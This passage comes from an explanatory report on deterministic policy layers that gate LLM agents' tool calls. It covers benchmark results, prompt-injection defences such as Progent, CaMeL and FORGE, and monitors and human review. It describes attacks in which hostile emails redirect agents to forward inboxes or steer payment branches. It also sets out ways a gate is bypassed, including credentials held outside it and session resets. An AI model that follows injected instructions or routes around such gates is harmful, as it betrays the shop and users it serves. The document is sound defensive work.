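Over all 199 tasks, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

The increase in utility is harder to interpret, because a run that completes the task but breaks a rule adds nothing to utility. If a gate makes the agent reach the same result by a permitted route, utility rises even though the agent completes no more tasks than before. This probably explains much of the larger gain for Qwen3-32B on the shop tasks, from 25.5% to 53.3%. Without a gate, only 37.7% of its runs obeyed the rules, so its utility could not have been higher than that.

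Gating tool calls noticeably slows tasks on a self-hosted model. Ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no gate.

Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with two common alternatives on SOPBench's customer-service procedures, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and 40 tasks in each of seven areas, such as banking and healthcare:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks handled safely | Added time per task |
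|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

Putting the procedure in the prompt worked less well as procedures got longer. The agent completed 87% of permitted tasks when the procedure had one or two conditions, and 18% when it had ten or more. ContrAgent's agent completed every permitted task with ten or more conditions.

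ContrAgent lowered success on some kinds of task, which the averages don't show. On tasks with only one or two conditions, success fell from 93% without a gate to 78% with ContrAgent. In healthcare, it fell from 90% to 83%. Xiao and colleagues found that the healthcare agent received the rejection message and could have tried again but didn't, so a gate preserves useful work only if the agent responds sensibly to being blocked.

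ContrAgent's gate kept safety at 98% with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while safety under the prompted procedure fell from 94% to 45%. Success with ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68%, because refusing bad calls doesn't make the agent better at finding good ones.

### What 100% conformance means

Agent-C's perfect conformance score means that the agents obeyed the rules as Kamath and colleagues had encoded them. The researchers prove that a call Agent-C permits never makes it impossible for a run to satisfy the rules if it could before the call. They also prove that every run that ends without the error status obeys the rules. A score below 100% would therefore mostly indicate a bug.

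The proofs don't cover clauses that nobody encoded or false data from a tool. For example, an audit by Yu and colleagues found violations that both their gate and their measuring rules had missed.

The harm score is a somewhat more independent test, because Kamath and colleagues listed the harmful calls for each adversarial task by hand. But they also wrote the tasks, and there are only 34 of them. Even if these were a random sample of real attacks, finding no harm in all 34 would be compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 9%.

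A similar qualification applies to ContrAgent's 98%. Xiao and colleagues compiled their contracts from the structured trees of conditions that SOPBench supplies for its procedures. A shop with a policy written in ordinary English would first have to translate it correctly into a structured form.

Harm can also occur without any forbidden call. Of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only made the agent write something in its reply.

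### When blocking makes the run worse

Elkoussy and Perez compared two ways of responding to a violation, using the seven models and arithmetic procedures from their compliance tests. Under *block-and-warn*, the gate rejects the call and explains why, but allows it if the agent repeats it with the same arguments. Under *soft-block*, the gate ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The table gives compliance scores:

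| Model | No gate | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| Average | 0.764 | 0.855 | 0.747 |

Block-and-warn helped five of the seven models, and correct answers rose by about two percentage points on average. The two models it hurt had the highest scores without a gate. Soft-block was the worst setting for three models and the best for Qwen3.5-397B, so no single setting suits every model. (Elkoussy and Perez say soft-block was worst for four models, but their figures show three.)

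These scores measure how much of the procedure the agent followed, not how much damage it did. When soft-block ends a run early, every required call the agent has not yet made counts against it. If a refund agent keeps trying to pay without approval, ending the run might lower its compliance score but would protect the shop's money. Block-and-warn has the opposite weakness, because it would let the refund through on the second attempt. Elkoussy and Perez found that agents rarely retried a blocked call, but a dishonest customer could press an agent to retry.

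The results favour giving agents an explanation and a chance to recover. A shop can do this by rejecting an unapproved refund every time the agent tries it, explaining why, and letting the agent request approval.

### Half-finished transactions

The arithmetic tools in that experiment have no lasting effects, so ending a run leaves nothing to clean up. Real tools do have lasting effects, and Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping partway through a transaction can itself cause harm.

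Suppose a customer wants to exchange a $40 jacket for one that costs $55. The agent cancels the original order and then tries to place the new one, but the gate blocks it because nobody has approved the price difference. The rules allowed the cancellation and required the block, but the customer now has no jacket on order. If the gate also ends the run, nobody may notice until the customer complains.

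The best remedy is to check the conditions for the whole exchange before its first irreversible step. A rule such as ¬cancel W approve exchange prevents the agent from cancelling until somebody has approved the replacement and its price. The shop could also offer a single exchange tool that makes both changes or neither. If the exchange can still fail halfway, the gate needs a prepared way to undo the completed part, such as restoring the old order. Payments are harder to undo because the shop may be unable to recover money it has sent.

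The refund monitor is a simpler case. If the agent has already issued a refund and proposes a second, the gate should block that call but let the run continue, because the customer still needs the confirmation.

### Choosing a response

The response should depend on how much damage the call could do, whether the agent can fix the problem, and how reliable the propositions are. Elkoussy and Perez give each rule a severity level for this purpose, ranging from a log entry to a block. For a shop, reasonable choices would be:

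| Violation | Response | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| A minor rule, with no lasting effect | Log it and allow the call | The agent writes "one moment, please" in the same turn as an order lookup |
| A serious rule, and the agent can supply what is missing | Block the call every time and name the missing step | The supervisor has withdrawn the approval |
| A skipped step with one obvious replacement | Redirect | The agent opens an order before the identity check |
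| Uncertain evidence about a costly action | Hold the call and ask a person | A judge is 65% sure that an email grants approval |
| A problem that appears only in the result | Undo it if possible, and otherwise alert a person | The payment provider sends $400 instead of $40 |
| A required action still missing at the end | Remind the agent, then use the fallback | The customer has no confirmation |

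Redirecting needs care because the gate then chooses the agent's action. An unnecessary identity check does little harm, but sending money to a different account could do a lot, so a refund to the wrong card should lead to a block or a question rather than an automatic correction.

Asking a person works only if it happens rarely enough for that person to read each case. If a shop sends every $5 refund to a supervisor, the supervisor will probably start approving everything without reading it.

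Ending the run is appropriate when an agent keeps proposing forbidden calls after clear explanations or appears to be following an attacker's instructions. Before the run ends, the program around the agent should record which payments, cancellations and messages have gone through and which are still due, and give that list to whoever takes over the case.

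## What a deterministic policy layer can be trusted to do

A *policy layer* is deterministic code between an agent and its tools that permits or denies actions by explicit rules. The refund gate is a simple example. If a shop lets an agent pay refunds because it relies on the gate to stop bad ones, the gate becomes a *trusted component*, meaning that the shop's case for safety fails if the gate is wrong. A component can be trusted in this sense without being reliable, so it should be small enough for people to inspect, and the agent should have no way to change it.

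*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) follows the typical division, treating the policy engine, the code that intercepts actions, the sandbox controls and the audit log as trusted, and language models and classifiers as untrusted. A model may propose anything, but its output can affect the world only through the trusted code.

### Conditions for trusting the monitor

A six-state table is easily small enough to inspect. Whether the monitor deserves trust depends mostly on the system around it.

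Every action has to pass through the gate, a requirement that *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) calls *complete mediation*. An automaton can't provide this by itself. If the refund agent knows the payment provider's password, it can pay a customer without calling the refund tool, and the monitor's state won't change. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, therefore keep the credentials behind the gate. They also warn that hiding a tool from the agent's list is not enough if the tool still accepts calls. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes mediation as an operational problem, because agents in real companies may already have credentials or direct access to files. One response is to check at a lower level, as *Kairos* (2026) does by intercepting file changes and network requests.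 It keeps the file changes in a separate layer so that it can undo them.

The record of events also has to be accurate, which is harder when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, in which a rule caps total transfers at $5,000 and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, it permits all three because none has completed yet, but if it adds up requests, it denies the third. The refund monitor has the same flaw if *refund* holds only when the tool reports success, because two simultaneous calls would both be checked while the monitor is still in *approved*. The separate *refund requested* event suggested earlier prevents this.

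The agent must not be able to change the rules, the counters or the monitor's state. The table can sit in a separate process, but the state is harder to protect because something has to determine which run each event belongs to. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a product in which the caller supplies a session ID and every new session starts with an empty history, so a limit on the number of calls applies only within one session. Losing the history also disables any rule that forbids something after an earlier event, although rules that require an earlier event still protect the shop. For refunds, a new session would put the monitor back in *start*. The agent would need a new authentication and a new approval, but the monitor would have no record that the customer had already received a refund. The shop should therefore store the state under the order number instead of the session ID.

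Finally, the policy layer has to deny the call when something fails. A DFA always has a next state, but the labelling function can time out and the program can crash. In Millstone and colleagues' design, the gate blocks a call if it can't establish the agent's identity or load and evaluate the policy, and it denies a call that waits too long for approval. The refund monitor ignores any call for which it has no proposition, so it meets this condition only with a list of permitted tools in front of it.

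The trusted part also includes everything that decides whether a proposition holds. If a language model decides when *approve* holds, the shop is relying on that model, however carefully the table has been checked. *AgentKernel* lists two model-based checks inside its trusted core as a weakness. *Agenra* (2026) verifies the core that checks calls and uses up quotas and approvals with the proof assistant Lean, but still relies on the Python code around that core and the descriptions of what each tool does.

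### Permissions for each tool

The simplest kind of policy layer gives an agent permission to use particular tools with particular arguments. In Shi, He and colleagues' *Progent* (2025), each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on the arguments. Progent applies rules that forbid before rules that allow, and blocks any call that matches no rule.

The right permissions depend on the task, and sometimes on information the agent finds as it works. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. At first the agent only needs to find that email. The list includes summarising the user's recent emails and posting the summary to Slack, which requires more tools. But one of those emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox, which would also require another tool.

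Progent has a language model write the first policy from the user's request and propose changes as results arrive. A logic solver then compares the old policy P with the new policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change would permit something new, so it needs approval. This means an attacker who fools the language model can't silently gain a permission. The first policy isn't checked this way, but the model writes it before reading any untrusted content.

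On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. Progent had little effect on ordinary tasks in either. In these tests, however, an automatic approver accepted every request for new permissions, so the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to the results. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the policy changes were expansions, so the review needn't take much time.

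Progent's rules describe single calls and don't track the sequence of calls. They can limit a refund to $42 and to order 1182, but if a supervisor withdraws the approval, the language model has to detect this and remove the permission. The refund automaton removes the permission itself, provided the labelling function detects the withdrawal.

### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, protects the agent's plan from anything the agent reads later. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model reads untrusted content, such as emails, and extracts values from it. An interpreter runs the plan and tags every value with its source and permitted readers. Policies check these tags before each tool call. An instruction hidden in an email can't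 add a step to the plan, because the planning model never receives the email.

The email can still affect which steps run, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls *branch steering*. Suppose the plan is to pay the refund if a supervisor has approved it. A forged email could lead the second model to extract the value "approved", and the interpreter would then follow the plan's payment branch. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents, but untrusted data can still determine which planned branch runs, though it can't create new branches. For the refund, a policy could use the source tag to accept an approval only from the approvals database.

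Strict separation of trusted and untrusted data can stop a lot of legitimate work. Palumbo and colleagues tested a policy from FIDES, a Microsoft system that also labels data as trusted or untrusted. The policy forbids any consequential call once the agent's context contains untrusted content. They compared it with their own *provenance* policy, which asks whether the user requested the action and where its target came from. All four versions below used GPT-4o and repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

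| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| List of permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

Palumbo and colleagues ran the FIDES policy inside their own system. Compared with the simple list of tools, this provenance policy stopped another 2.2% of attacks but lost about 11% of ordinary tasks. That could be a good trade for an agent that makes payments, but it is probably a bad one for an agent that manages a calendar. FIDES itself may complete more tasks, because it also has a planner that can hide untrusted results from the agent.

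### Datalog policies across several agents

Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, uses Datalog, a database language in which rules derive new facts from recorded ones. One rule blocks any external email that depends on both untrusted input and secret data. Another carries dependence through intermediate steps, so an email that depends on a summary also depends on the document it summarizes.

FORGE stores events in a graph that shows which earlier events may have influenced each one. This helps when several agents work at once. Suppose one agent obtains approval for order 1182 while another tries to refund order 1190. If both agents share one refund monitor, it accepts the approval for order 1182 and permits the refund for order 1190. In the graph, the refund doesn't depend on that approval, so FORGE can block it. A separate monitor for each order would also solve this problem, but it wouldn't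 track how secret data spreads between agents. Xiao and colleagues point out that FORGE's rules can require a past event but not a later one, so the rules can't track a confirmation that is still due.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a system of GPT-4.1 agents that look for links between drugs and health problems. An agent must get approval before reading drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. In 15 runs without enforcement, the agents read labels without approval 40 times. With FORGE they never did, and all 15 answers were still correct. When FORGE blocked them, the agents asked for approval and tried again, which raised the average time per run from 59 to 67 seconds.

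The same system raised average success on τ²-bench across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on shop tasks. The gains came mainly from tasks where FORGE had blocked a call, which suggests that many of those calls were mistakes and that the agents could correct them. However, Gemini's airline score fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

### ContrAgent on recorded attacks

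Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on AgentDojo by replaying recorded runs. Their main rule blocks a call with side effects if its target first appeared in a tool's output, wasn't named by the user, and isn't a legitimate target for the task. This rule reduced attack success across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly stopped 0.8% of ordinary tasks. For GPT-4o under the benchmark's main attack, it reduced attack success from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed 71.8% of ordinary tasks instead of 72.6%. A trained classifier stopped slightly more attacks, but with it the agent completed only 41.9% of ordinary tasks.

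The lower figure of 1.7% does not show how well those rules would work against new attacks, because they came from the same recorded attacks used to test them and included the attackers' addresses.

Even the 5.3% may be optimistic for a real deployment. The list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a shop wouldn't have. The replay also counts an attack as stopped at the first blocked call, although a live agent might try another route. However, the comparison may understate success on ordinary tasks, because it counts a blocked task as failed even if a live agent could have recovered.

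These results can't be used to rank the designs, because the tests had very different baseline attack success rates. Without the layer being tested, attacks succeeded 18.0% of the time in ContrAgent's pooled test, 39.9% in Progent's and 14.1% in FORGE's.

### Products released in 2026

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a policy layer that Amazon released for general use on 3 March 2026. A gateway outside the agent's code checks each tool request against rules written in the Cedar language. The gateway blocks everything by default, but it protects only the traffic that passes through it.

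Cedar evaluates one request at a time. In the summer of 2026, AWS added Dogwood, an extension that can check earlier events. One of its example rules permits a sale of shares only if somebody approved the same sale within the past hour. A shop could write the refund's approval rule in much the same way, but AWS limits each condition to the past 24 hours. An approval from Friday wouldn't count on Monday, and a ban on second refunds would expire a day after the first refund.

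According to InfoQ, rules with these conditions also lose the automated analysis that Cedar supports. ContrAgent can search its temporal rules for conflicts, however, so not every rule about order has this limitation. Dogwood doesn't yet support rules that require an action to happen eventually, but they are on its roadmap.

On 2 April, Microsoft (2026) released an open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, which also enforces deterministic policies at run time. On 20 May it added FIDES to its Agent Framework (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). These releases show that companies consider such layers practical enough to sell or support, but they are not evidence of how many violations the layers prevent in use.

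### Harms that need no forbidden call

A policy layer can't detect harm when the tool calls look the same as those for permitted work. Suppose a customer is entitled to a refund and the agent tells them they aren't. The agent makes no forbidden call, and the monitor stays in *start*. Most of the attacks that ContrAgent missed likewise changed what the agent wrote or merely distracted it. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call with values that were legitimate for the task. Shi and colleagues give another example, in which an attacker persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product over equally permitted ones.

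Checking tool calls can also be too late to protect information, because an agent that has read a secret can reveal it in an ordinary reply. Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda therefore also filter what tools return. They tested this on simulated versions of the business systems Jira and ServiceNow, and counted a failure when protected data reached the agent or its answer, or when a forbidden change went through. In their main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of requests that the agent fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, although the share it fulfilled safely rose.

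Filtering still left some leaks. In four answers, the agent worked out an exact protected value it had never received. In another run, it learned something from the number of rows left after filtering. No rule about a single field would catch this kind of inference.

### Adding learned monitors and human review

A learned monitor can detect problems in a reply's text that nobody wrote a rule for. It can also be wrong, so it is safest to let it make decisions stricter but never looser. The gate can hold a confirmation message that the monitor flags as possibly misleading, but it should still block an unapproved refund that the monitor classifies as harmless. FORGE supports this arrangement because its rules can call classifiers, and a denial always overrides a permission. AWS's gateway policies have been able to use the results of content checks since June 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon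 Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026).

The policy layer in turn limits the damage when the learned monitor fails. Microsoft advises designers to assume that anything an agent can do for a user could also happen through a model's mistake or an attack. If the gate caps refunds at $42 each and 100 a day, an agent that gets past every other check can pay out at most $4,200 a day through the refund tool. This limit would hold even if the agent were deliberately working against the shop. Researchers in *AI control* look for safeguards with this property.

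People can judge cases that neither rules nor models settle, but they can't read every run. Suppose 100 of 10,000 refund runs contain a violation, and the rules catch 75 of them, which then stay out of the review queue. If a learned monitor catches half of the remaining 25 and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 good runs, reviewers would receive about 210 cases, of which only 12 or 13 would be real violations. Reducing the learned monitor's false-alarm rate to 0.5% would cut the queue to about 62 cases.

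Millstone and colleagues also require a reviewer's approval to reach the gate through a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge, and they tie each approval to the exact request. Otherwise an agent could get approval for $40 and then pay $400. The gate can check that the approval exists, matches the call and hasn't been used before. As *Agenra* acknowledges, it can't check whether the reviewer made a good decision, so the shop should occasionally have a second person review a sample of approved refunds.
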